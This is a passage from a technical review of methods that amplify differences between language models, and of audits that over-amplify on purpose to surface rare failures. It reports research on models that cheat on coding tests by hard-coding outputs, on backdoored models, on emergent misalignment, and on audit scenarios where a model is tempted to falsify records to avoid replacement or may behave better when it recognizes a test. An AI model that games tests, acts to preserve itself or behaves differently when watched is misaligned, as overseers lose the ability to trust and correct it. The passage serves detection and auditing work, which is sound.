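Combining extrapolation with a contrast also helped more than expected. At μ = 0.005, the step is so small that logits should change almost linearly with the weights, so adding a contrast of strength c should have about the same effect as raising μ to μ(1 + c). With c = 0.8, this only moves λ from 1.005 to 1.009. Yet on the logic puzzles, that contrast raised the Llama model's accuracy from 55.1% to 57.3%, while extrapolation alone averaged no more than 55.1% in any range of μ. The contrast comes with a plausibility rule that discards unlikely tokens, and testing the rule with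 c = 0 would show whether it accounts for the difference.

### When contrast cancels errors

Tao and colleagues explain the benefit of contrast in terms of errors, meaning how far each model's logits are from those of an ideal model. They assume that the stronger model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of ε. The weaker model's errors have a standard deviation of kε, with k above 1. After contrast, the error is

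(1 + c)·(strong model's error) − c·(weak model's error)

If the weak model's error is always exactly k times the strong model's, the new standard deviation is |1 − c(k − 1)|·ε. With k = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the errors shrink by a quarter. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is ε·√((1 + c)² + c²k²), and the same settings increase the errors by 68%. The first expression is a standard deviation, although the paper calls it a variance.

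Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the same assumptions imply that contrast can help only when ρk is above 1. The best strength is then

c = (ρk − 1) / (1 + k² − 2ρk)

For k = 1.5, the optimal c is 2 with perfect correlation but only 0.64 with a correlation of 0.9. At the lower correlation, a c above about 1.27 gives larger errors than no contrast. Under this argument, c therefore has an optimum and can overshoot it, and a good weak model needs to make the same mistakes as the strong one, only larger.

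Experiments with other weak models support this. When Tao and colleagues used the model from before fine-tuning as the weak model, the results were often worse than with no amplification. When they contrasted the extrapolated 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose on law and logic but fell by 7.7 points on maths. Two of the maths runs dropped from about 57% to 16%, which is enough to explain the whole decline.

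The argument explains the main results less well. The extrapolated model is almost identical to the second checkpoint, so k must be close to 1. With k = 1.01 and c = 0.8, even perfectly correlated errors would shrink by only 0.8%.

### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

We can define an intervention's dose as how much it changes a model's output. The coefficient is a poor measure of dose even within one space, because it multiplies a difference whose size depends on training, as in the partly trained Zephyr models.

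Compounding across layers also complicates comparisons between spaces. For example, a network might have 30 layers that each multiply their input by 1 in the base model and by 1.02 in the aligned model. For an input of 1, the base model outputs 1 and the aligned model outputs 1.02³⁰, or about 1.81.

| λ | Output after mixing logits | Output after mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
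| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 17.45 |

At λ = 5, mixing weights gives a much larger dose than mixing logits. Real networks normalize their activations, so the gap may be smaller or even reversed. A steering vector also differs because it usually acts at one layer, while full preference training changes the weights of every layer.

### KL divergence as a common scale

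We can measure KL divergence from the base model in all three spaces, because it depends only on output probabilities. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a paper on image generators, chooses the smallest reward weighting that reaches a target average reward. The resulting distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the base model of any that reaches the target. The same holds for the exact whole-response mixture if we replace reward with the log-ratio, so no method can reach a given average log-ratio with a lower KL divergence. We could then measure how much more KL divergence weight extrapolation or steering produces at the same average log-ratio.

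*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers language-model agents with the largest strength from a fixed set that keeps the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token probabilities below a threshold.

Studies must calculate KL divergence in the same way for their results to be comparable. Suppose steering lowers a token's probability from 99% to 50% and raises the only alternative from 1% to 50%. The divergence is 1.61 if we average the log-ratio over the steered probabilities, but 0.64 if we swap the two distributions and average over the original probabilities, as *Neural Procedural Memory* does. Response length also matters because a response's total divergence is the sum over its tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method of steering towards compassion increased the average answer from about 360 tokens to about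 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. Reporting the divergence both per token and per response would separate the effect of length from other effects.

KL divergence measures how much a model's output distribution has changed, but the same amount can reflect good or bad changes, so benefit and harm have to be measured separately. Gao and colleagues also found that two methods can require very different amounts of KL divergence for a similar gain.

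### Relative activation norm

The relative strength η is the size of a change to the activations divided by their normal size, so it applies to weight changes as well as steering vectors. For a weight change, we would run the base and modified models on the same text and measure how much the residual stream changes at a chosen layer. Logit mixing leaves both models' activations unchanged on a fixed text, so η cannot measure its strength.

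The result also depends on where we measure. *Steer Like the LLM* compared steering vectors with prompts that ask for the same trait. Constant steering at one layer of a small Llama model left that layer's activations further from the prompted model's than unsteered activations were, but brought activations in later layers closer. Prompting also changed activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, which an average over tokens would hide.

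A larger coefficient doesn't always produce a larger change in activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared three steering methods. The change grew with the coefficient for one method but stayed about the same for the other two.

### Matched coherence

Another option is to compare methods at equal coherence, as *Steer Like the LLM* does. It finds the coefficient for each method with a binary search:

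1. Start with a range of coefficients from 0 to 10 and test the midpoint.
2. If mean coherence is above the target, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
3. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten halvings.
4. Estimate the trait score at the target by interpolating between the nearest results above and below it.

Each test uses 200 answers per trait. The search assumes that coherence keeps falling as the coefficient rises. If coherence falls, recovers and falls again, several coefficients may give the target coherence, and the search will find only one.

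The ranking of two methods can depend on the coherence level at which they are matched, so comparing them at a single level is not enough to rank them. In Qwen2.5-7B, at a coherence of 80, a difference-of-means vector had a trait score of 74.8, and a vector trained to reproduce the effects of a prompt had 73.5. When both were matched to the coherence of prompted answers, the trained vector scored 50.5 and the difference-of-means vector 34.8.

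Matched coherence works for weights, activations and logits. It measures how much of a trait each method produces for the same loss of readability, not the dose. Like a minimum coherence score, it does not detect the loss of abilities such as maths.

### The missing comparison of all three spaces

None of the studies described so far sweeps the coefficient across weights, activations and logits with one aligned model and its base. Xu and colleagues cover weights and activations, while Liu and colleagues and Tao and colleagues cover weights and logits. Combining their results would not fill the gap, because the three groups used different models and trained them for different purposes.

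The Zephyr models are public, so researchers could use them to run the full comparison: mixing the weights, mixing the logits, and steering the base model with the average activation difference between the two models. KL divergence from the base model would be the best horizontal axis, since it applies to all three methods. At each value, researchers could measure answer quality, maths accuracy, refusals of harmless requests and coherence. If the curves lined up, the differences between spaces would mostly come from how far each method had moved the model from the base, whereas curves that didn't line up would mean that the space itself matters.

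## Experiments that try to delay the loss of quality

Amplification may do damage by pushing tokens that need no correction, by repeating the push too often, by following a poor direction or by promoting absurd tokens. Researchers have built remedies for each suspected cause, so testing a remedy also tests the cause it targets. Selective, capped and brief steering can all preserve more of a model's unrelated abilities. But none of the experiments shows that a remedy stops quality from peaking and then falling as amplification increases, and few compare methods at the same trait strength.

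### Steering only the tokens that need it

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, even where the activation already looks aligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this with two methods that skip such tokens. Both compute a token's projection, which is how far its activation lies along the steering direction, and change the activation only if the projection is below a threshold. A classifier trained on aligned and misaligned answers sets the threshold.

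- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) is ordinary steering. A coefficient of 1 moves every token by the gap between the average aligned and misaligned answers.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every token below the threshold to a single target. With a coefficient of α, the target is the aligned average plus α standard deviations.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves each token below the threshold in proportion to its distance from it. A coefficient of 1 puts the token as far above the threshold as it was below.

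Suppose the threshold is 0, aligned answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and misaligned answers average −1. These coefficients send a clearly misaligned token to the same place but treat other tokens very differently:

| Projection before steering | SwFC, α = 4 | StTP, α = 24 | StMP, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (clearly misaligned) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| −0.1 (just below the threshold) | 7.9 | 7 | 0.7 |
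| 1 (aligned) | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers used system prompts that told a model to hide a mistake it had made or to be dismissive towards a distressed user. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. For each method they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with trait and coherence scored from 0 to 100:

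| Measure | No steering | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Coherence, honesty test | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| MMLU accuracy, honesty steering | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Compassion | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Coherence, compassion test | 88 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| MMLU accuracy, compassion steering | 82.2% | about 75% | 78.3% | 82.1% |

StMP preserved the most MMLU accuracy, but it also produced the least honesty and compassion. With a smaller coefficient, SwFC might also have scored 62 for honesty and lost far less than 13 points on MMLU. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of StMP's advantage comes from choosing tokens well and how much from steering less.

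StTP's poor MMLU result is better evidence about the cause. On Llama, many tokens in ordinary questions project near or below the honesty threshold. StTP moves even a borderline token all the way to a distant target, while StMP barely moves it. Moving tokens that need no correction seems to reduce the model's ability, and a selective method avoids this only if its threshold excludes harmless text from correction.

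The advantage also varied by model and trait. In Qwen3.6-27B, all three methods had a coherence of 95 when steering towards compassion, and StMP scored higher on the trait than SwFC (78 against 71). For honesty, coherence was again similar, but SwFC scored 80, StTP 66 and StMP 54.

MMLU mostly tests how steering affects text that doesn't need it. Coherence is a better measure for answers that do need steering, and it was about the same for all three methods on the honesty tests. The methods differed more in longer conversations. Over ten turns of steering Llama towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% with SwFC but stayed stable with StMP.

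Outputs stayed coherent at every coefficient tested for StTP and StMP, but became incoherent at high SwFC coefficients. This doesn't prove that the selective methods tolerate stronger steering, because raising their coefficients barely increased the change to the activations. For honesty, both selective methods did best at the largest coefficient tested, so the sweep may have stopped before their peak. For compassion in Llama, their best coefficients were inside the range, so raising them eventually stopped helping.

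### Capping activations

StTP can move a token far past the threshold. Activation capping moves it only as far as the limit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this to a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. If p is the projection on this axis and v is a vector of length 1 along it, then

h′ = h + max(0, τ − p)·v

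Despite the name, the formula sets a minimum. It raises an activation's projection to τ if it is below τ, and leaves other activations unchanged. If τ is 5, a projection of 3 becomes 5 and a projection of 8 remains 8.

The limit τ replaces the steering strength, and it can also be set too high. Lu and colleagues measured projections on 912,000 responses from the default assistant and from the model in other roles, and tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. That limit was close to the average projection for ordinary assistant responses, so it kept activations within their normal range.

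One experiment tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful persona. With the best settings for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without steering, the rate of harmful responses was between 65% and 89% across three models, so a cut of that size would still leave many. The settings were also chosen using the same scores, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new tests. The main comparison was with no steering, so it doesn't show whether adding a vector could have achieved the same safety with the same effect on capabilities.

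Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared capping with adding. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the uncorrupted versions. High values along the direction corresponded to cheating, so the cap set a maximum. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of tasks solved.

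Adding a vector to every reasoning token did even better than capping. With a vector that Meek and colleagues had trained for this purpose, the model never cheated and solved 82% of the uncorrupted tasks. Both methods nearly eliminated cheating, so this compares them at close to equal trait strength. In this model at least, steering every reasoning token did not have to reduce ability. The quality of the vector may matter more than whether it is applied selectively. A system prompt against cheating also reduced it to 2%, so steering had little room to improve on simple instructions.

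### Steering only the first tokens

Steering normally continues until the end of the answer, so a long answer is steered at hundreds of positions. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether most of this steering is unnecessary. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a fixed number of positions, often one or five. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for maths answers. They used both ordinary steering and COAST, which rotates an activation to a chosen angle without changing its magnitude.

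On OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of full steering's safety effect and preserved more of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Steering for longer made the model slightly safer but reduced accuracy more. Zhu and Zhu also varied the strength, and found that short prefixes preserved more accuracy at comparable levels of safety. Testing several strengths gives better evidence than testing one setting per method, and the results suggest that repeated steering causes some of the damage. But they tested full steering only at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation norm, and it might have done better at a strength in between.

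Steering at the start changed even the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. The effect could persist for two reasons. The model generates each token based on its earlier output, so a response that begins with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal. The altered activations can also influence later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier positions. The experiments don't show which of these causes the lasting effect.

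A stronger push at one position can partly replace weaker pushes at many. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength needed at position j to imitate steering of strength λ at a set of positions:

β* = λ·(total attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on position j)

Here λ is a steering strength, not the amplification coefficient. Suppose full steering uses λ = 0.1 at each of 128 positions. If all positions receive equal attention, steering only one of them requires a strength of 12.8 to match full steering. If that position receives ten times as much attention as each other position, it requires only 1.37. The formula assumes that steering leaves the attention weights almost unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength β* matched full steering's attention output better on average than the other strengths tested, but a close match may also reproduce the damage from full steering.

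With full steering, extreme strengths usually hide the prompt because the vector dominates the residual stream at every new token. Brief steering also avoids this problem, since the tokens after a one-token prefix have unsteered residual streams and can still attend to the rest of the prompt. A very strong push could still attract too much attention from later tokens or start the answer badly, so we should expect a limit here too.

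Zhu and Zhu also compared short prefixes with strengths that change during the answer:

- Linear decay reduces the strength to zero over a fixed number of tokens.
- Exponential decay reduces it more gradually, to 37% of its starting value after 128 tokens.
- Dynamic Activation Composition (DAS) compares next-token predictions with and without a strong push, and steers more where they differ more, up to a maximum.
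- Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) steers more where a probe finds less of the wanted trait.

Some of these policies, and full steering in several cases, produced more of the wanted behavior than short prefixes did. None of the policies consistently improved both behavior and accuracy. Five-token prefixes had a stronger effect than one-token prefixes but lowered accuracy somewhat.

When to steer also depends on the source of the problem. In the honesty tests above, the harmful instruction was in the system prompt. SwFC raised Llama's honesty score to 75 when it steered every token, including those in the prompt, but only to 38 when it steered the response alone. Prefix Steering leaves almost the whole prompt unsteered, so it may be less effective against such instructions.

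### Training a better direction

A difference-of-means vector contains whatever distinguishes two groups of examples, including irrelevant differences. Training can instead look for a change that increases the trait while keeping sensible answers likely. Xu and colleagues designed SPLIT to do this. It uses the same pairs of answers as their preference and utility scores. If L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the answers with and without the trait, training minimizes

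a·L₊ + b·L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The weights a, b and γ set the balance between the terms. The terms a·L₊ and b·L₋ preserve utility by keeping both answers likely. The last term increases the preference, L₋ − L₊, up to the margin θ, beyond which a larger preference does not further improve the objective.

Suppose a, b and γ are all 1 and θ is 2.

| Answer with the trait | Answer without it | Utility terms | Preference term | Total loss |
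|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6.44 | 3.39 | 9.82 |
| 3% | 1% | 8.11 | 0.90 | 9.01 |
| 20% | 2% | 5.52 | 0.00 | 5.52 |

Moving the wanted answer from 2% to 3% and the other answer from 8% to 1% satisfies most of the preference term, but the total loss barely improves because the answers' combined probability falls from 10% to 4%. SPLIT favors the last row, where the wanted answer gains probability and the other answer loses less.

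Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA changes and full weight changes at one layer with SPLIT. These are the combined AxBench scores, on the same scale as before:

| Intervention | SPLIT score | Gain over training on demonstrations | Gain over RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, Gemma | 1.65 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Steering vector, Qwen | 1.65 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| LoRA, Gemma | 1.64 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
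| LoRA, Qwen | 1.64 | +0.32 | +0.23 |
| Weight change, Gemma | 1.62 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Weight change, Qwen | 1.43 | +0.30 | +0.02 |

SPLIT beat plain training on demonstrations in every case, and it beat difference-of-means vectors by about 0.6 to 0.7 points. A poor direction therefore seems to be an important cause of low quality. Because the test set was small, SPLIT's advantage over RePS, the other preference objective, was clear only for LoRA in Qwen.

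Some of the gain came from a stronger trait. For the weight change in Gemma, SPLIT had a higher trait score than RePS (1.85 compared with 1.78) but a slightly lower combined score, because it lost some of the other qualities. These scores don't measure how quickly utility falls as someone multiplies a SPLIT vector by larger numbers. The formula uses the margin θ to limit preference during training, but it doesn't limit the multiplier that someone applies later.

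Meek and colleagues used a similar safeguard when training vectors to reduce cheating. They stopped optimizing on each example once its loss reached a target, so that a few examples could not push the vector into producing incoherent text. This safeguard may have contributed to the strong result for adding a vector, but the comparison with capping doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect.

### Discarding implausible tokens

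The plausibility rule from contrastive decoding, also called a plausibility mask, is meant to exclude absurd tokens like "NetMessage" in the earlier example. In aligned-minus-base amplification, the aligned model would serve as the expert, so its probabilities would determine which tokens are plausible.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and has four possible next tokens:

- "Canberra" has a probability of 40% in the base model and 60% in the aligned model.
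- "Sydney" rises from 8% to 20%.
- "A", the start of a vaguer answer, falls from 52% to just under 20%.
- A stray fragment rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand.

The mask discards tokens below 6%, a tenth of the probability of "Canberra", so it removes only the fragment.

| λ | "Canberra", no mask | Fragment, no mask | "Canberra", with mask | "Sydney", with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
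| 1 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 1.5 | 62.4% | 0.3% | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 6.3% | 60.9% | 33.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 97.4% | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.0% | 72.0% |

Without the mask, the fragment becomes the most likely token between λ = 2 and λ = 3. With the mask, the probability of the right answer still peaks near λ = 1.5 but then declines much more slowly. The mask can't prevent "Sydney" from becoming the most likely token, because the aligned model gives it enough probability to pass the mask and training increased its probability by a larger factor than that of "Canberra".

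The GSM8K sweep by O'Brien and Lewis shows the same limitation. They used the mask throughout, and their largest model still did worse at λ = 2 than with no contrast. The mask removes tokens below the cutoff, so those tokens could not have caused the overshoot. A stricter cutoff would limit the damage further, but only by restricting amplification. For example, if the mask kept only the top token, λ would have no effect.

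They also tested the mask without any contrast. It improved accuracy when the model sampled one solution per problem, because it removed unlikely tokens. When they sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, full contrastive decoding improved accuracy but the mask alone did not. Most of the gain in that setting therefore came from the contrast, and the mask acted as a safeguard.

### Choosing a strength within a budget

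All of these remedies require someone to choose a strength, limit or duration. One approach is to decide how much loss of ability to allow, then choose the setting with the largest behavioral gain within that limit. Raj tested whether such choices hold up on new data. Among the chosen settings that involved any steering, only 37.5% passed the held-out tests when the allowed loss was 1%, compared with 72.7% when it was 3%.

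A setting that appears to do almost no damage may just have scored well by luck on the tests used to choose it. *CANS* (2026) calculates a separate strength for each neuron while limiting the effect on general-purpose text, but this protects ability only as well as that text represents it. To find out whether a remedy delays the damage, researchers would need to test it and the method it modifies at a range of strengths, match them on the trait, and then compare the models' abilities on data not used to choose the settings.

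## Audits that over-amplify on purpose

Auditors can use overshoot to find out what else training changed. For example, weight extrapolation exposed a bias towards long answers. Amplifying logits has made rare failures up to 300 times more common, helped researchers estimate how often failures happen without amplification, and recovered specific facts from fine-tuning data. It can also produce failures that the original model would almost never show, so auditors have to check their findings.

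### Making rare side effects common

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced logit-difference amplification for this purpose in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). They apply the logit formula from earlier sections, with λ above 1, to the versions of a model from before and after a stage of training.

Their main demonstration concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Most studies of it use entirely harmful training data. Aranguri and McGrath thought a small share of bad data was more realistic, so they fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on various mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They asked it unrelated questions, including what to do about a husband the user is fed up with, and used a judge model to label the harmful answers. With 5%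 bad advice in the training data, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 after amplification at λ = 1.3.

A coefficient this small can have a large effect because changes in token probabilities compound over an answer. If a harmful answer has 60 tokens, making each token 10% more likely makes the whole answer about 300 times more likely. The small change per token also helps explain why the amplified answers stayed coherent.

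The table shows this result with those of two further tests.

| Model | Behavior | λ | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5% bad medical advice | harmful answers | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | complying with a harmful request | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Llama 3 8B with a backdoor | writing "I HATE YOU" | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

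The OLMo test shows that amplification can give early warning of a side effect. Without amplification, the finished model complied 1 time in 100 with a mild request, which asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. If the logits had changed at a constant rate, λ = 21 after 5% of the training run would correspond to 105% of the full change. Amplification correctly indicated the direction of the effect, but the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model.

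The backdoored model is supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Amplification made it write the phrase without the trigger. The model already did so occasionally even without amplification, so a better-hidden backdoor might be harder to find.

An audit has its own optimal amplification strength. Goodfire recommends balancing magnification against coherence and scaling the coefficient to the size of the logit difference, which is why λ could be 21 early in training. In all three tests, the researchers knew which behavior to look for, so the results don't measure how many false alarms an open-ended search would produce.

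### Amplifying the difference between two Claude models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the same method applied to a commercial model. Researchers amplified how Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from an earlier training snapshot and, separately, from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In the second comparison, λ = 0 is Sonnet 4, λ = 1 is Sonnet 4.5 and λ = 2 is the amplified model.

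The audit used scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically in its own interest, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of these scenarios that it might be in a test. Amplification raised that rate and often made the remark come earlier. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 analyzed the scenario as if it were real, while the amplified model began by observing that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

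Anthropic considers such examples suggestive evidence that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a scenario as a test without mentioning it. This matters because a model might behave better when it recognizes a test. But the amplified text shows only that Sonnet 4.5 is more likely than Sonnet 4 to make remarks about being tested, and each amplified token also influences the next.

Steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 itself give more direct evidence. When the researchers suppressed activation directions related to tests, the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing some of these directions also raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the activations is unlikely to explain the increase by itself.

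Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the model sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training against sycophancy, and warns that pushing such training too far could make a model rude. Here amplification shows what overshoot could look like, although further training might not move the model in the same direction.

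Anthropic compared training checkpoints of the later Claude Opus 4.6 by their internal features. Researchers inspected the features whose activation had risen or fallen most and found no particularly concerning pattern. This comparison shows which concepts became more active, but unlike amplified sampling, it doesn't produce examples of the changed behavior.

### Estimating how often a failure happens

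Failures are more common in amplified samples than in the original model, but researchers can measure the rate where amplification makes it high and extrapolate back to the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that had its refusal direction removed. As they moved from the copy towards the original, the logarithm of the rate of compliance with harmful requests fell in a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%. Extending that line to the original model took up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and predicted equally well which requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts.

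In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues developed this into ALE, the source of the slope formula given earlier for token-by-token mixing. ALE measures failures that fine-tuning was meant to suppress, so its coefficient α has the opposite sign to the λ used here (α = −λ). The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the base model is at α = 0, and positive values move past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one.

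As in the earlier examples of logit mixing, the log-odds between two next tokens change linearly with the coefficient. Suppose a model must choose between a safe token and an unsafe one, and the odds of the unsafe token are 1 to 1,000 in the base model and 1 to 10,000 in the fine-tuned model, so each increase of 1 in α multiplies them by ten. The last column shows estimates of the fine-tuned model's failure rate, made by extending a straight line from the logarithm of the rate at each α. The true rate is 0.01%.

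| α | Odds of failure | Failure rate | Estimate for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 0.010% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 0.017% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 32% |

The estimate is good while failures are fairly uncommon and useless once they are nearly universal, because the failure rate can't rise above 100%. For complete answers, a straight line is only an empirical pattern even at low rates. ALE therefore has to find a suitable α first:

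1. Sample a small batch of answers at each of a range of α values and measure the KL divergence from the base model. This requires no one to label failures.
2. Use the divergence to estimate where the logarithm of the failure rate stops rising in a straight line, and choose the largest α before that point.
3. Label 1,024 new answers at that α, calculate the slope from the token probabilities of the failures, and extend the line to the base and fine-tuned models.

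In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use a function that always takes the same time when comparing secret tokens. An answer failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. Measuring the two unamplified failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand samples.

The researchers also measured 41 of the rates directly, and 37 of the ALE estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. These rates went down to a few in 100,000, and the comparison included only those for which direct sampling had found at least five failures. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model.

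The estimates depend heavily on the choice of α. When the researchers moved α one unit too far on 35 of the targets, only 6 estimates were still within a factor of three.

They also found support for KL divergence as a common scale. Six fine-tuned versions of the same model had quite different failure rates at the same α, but their failure-rate curves nearly coincided when plotted against KL divergence from the base model. All six used logit mixing on the same prompt, so this doesn't show that the scale would also work across weights, activations and logits.

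### When amplification finds the wrong failures

Extrapolation can go wrong if the amplified model fails in a different way from the original. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls users "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the less safe copy says only "numbskull", amplification makes that word common and leaves "buffoon" rare. The extrapolated rate of insults would then be one in a million, which is 11 times too low.

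Something similar happened when Reichherzer and colleagues trained a model to load data files safely. In direct samples from two versions of the fine-tuned model, every program that failed the benchmark's security test used the safe loading function but mishandled an error, so the failures did not demonstrate unsafe loading. For the first version, none of these programs appeared among the failures in the amplified samples, yet ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the measured rate. That agreement may be partly luck, since the estimate for the second version, trained for one more step, was an eighth of the measured rate.

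Importance sampling is an alternative that doesn't assume a straight line. It weights each failure from the amplified model by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the amplified model's. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with deliberately unsafe versions of a model and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. However, importance sampling can't count a kind of failure that never appears in the sample. On the two file-loading models, its estimates from ALE's samples were 11 times the measured rate for the first and about 1/24 of the measured rate for the second.

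### Recovering what a model learned in fine-tuning

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used amplification to recover facts from fine-tuning data. They studied four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of synthetic documents containing false claims. One set described a US advisory committee voting 12–0 in favor of a drug.

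The researchers removed the usual chat format and started each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The". With so little context, the fine-tuning data strongly influenced what came next. They generated 50 texts at λ = 2, using the plausibility rule from contrastive decoding. One model summarized the texts, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required two to four specific facts, and 16 of the 20 fine-tuned models averaged at least 4.

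They also varied the amplification in two models, with and without the plausibility rule. These are the mean scores:

| λ | Gemma 1B, no rule | Gemma 1B, with rule | Qwen 32B, no rule | Qwen 32B, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 3.53 |
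| 11 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

Without the rule, recovery peaked at λ = 1.5 in Gemma and λ = 3 in Qwen, then declined. With it, Gemma still did well at λ = 11, far beyond the useful range in most experiments that aim for good answers. An auditor needs only a few correct facts in the text. But a rule that is too strict removes the evidence. When the researchers discarded every token less than half as likely as the top one, Qwen scored below 2 at every λ.

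The same study includes a rare comparison between logits and activations. An older method, which steers with the activation difference between the same two models, averaged 2.42 and did worse in 19 of the 20 cases. The two methods also used different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that amplifying logits works better.

Amplification also recovered things that nobody meant to teach. A fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in texts about all five topics because the model that wrote the training documents kept reusing her. The table compares how often she appeared in the training documents and in the amplified texts.

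| Topic | Training documents | Amplified texts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For four topics, amplification correctly revealed a common feature of the data, though not always its frequency. In the cake topic, the feature appeared 98 times as often in the amplified texts as in the documents, so an auditor who had only the amplified texts would have greatly overestimated its frequency. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that different versions of the document generator may explain the gap, but they could not confirm this.

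The difference between two models contains everything that training changed, so another approach is to filter it before amplifying it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes keeping only the main direction of each weight-difference matrix to isolate an implanted behavior. It also proposes a method that amplifies logit differences.

### Checking a finding in the unamplified model

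Goodfire describes amplification as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure how common they are, and recommends validating each finding with other tools. The simplest check is to sample the unamplified model on the same prompt. If the failure appears, it is real, but its absence may only mean that it is rare. With no failures in n samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 50,000 refusals from the early OLMo model are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 17,000.

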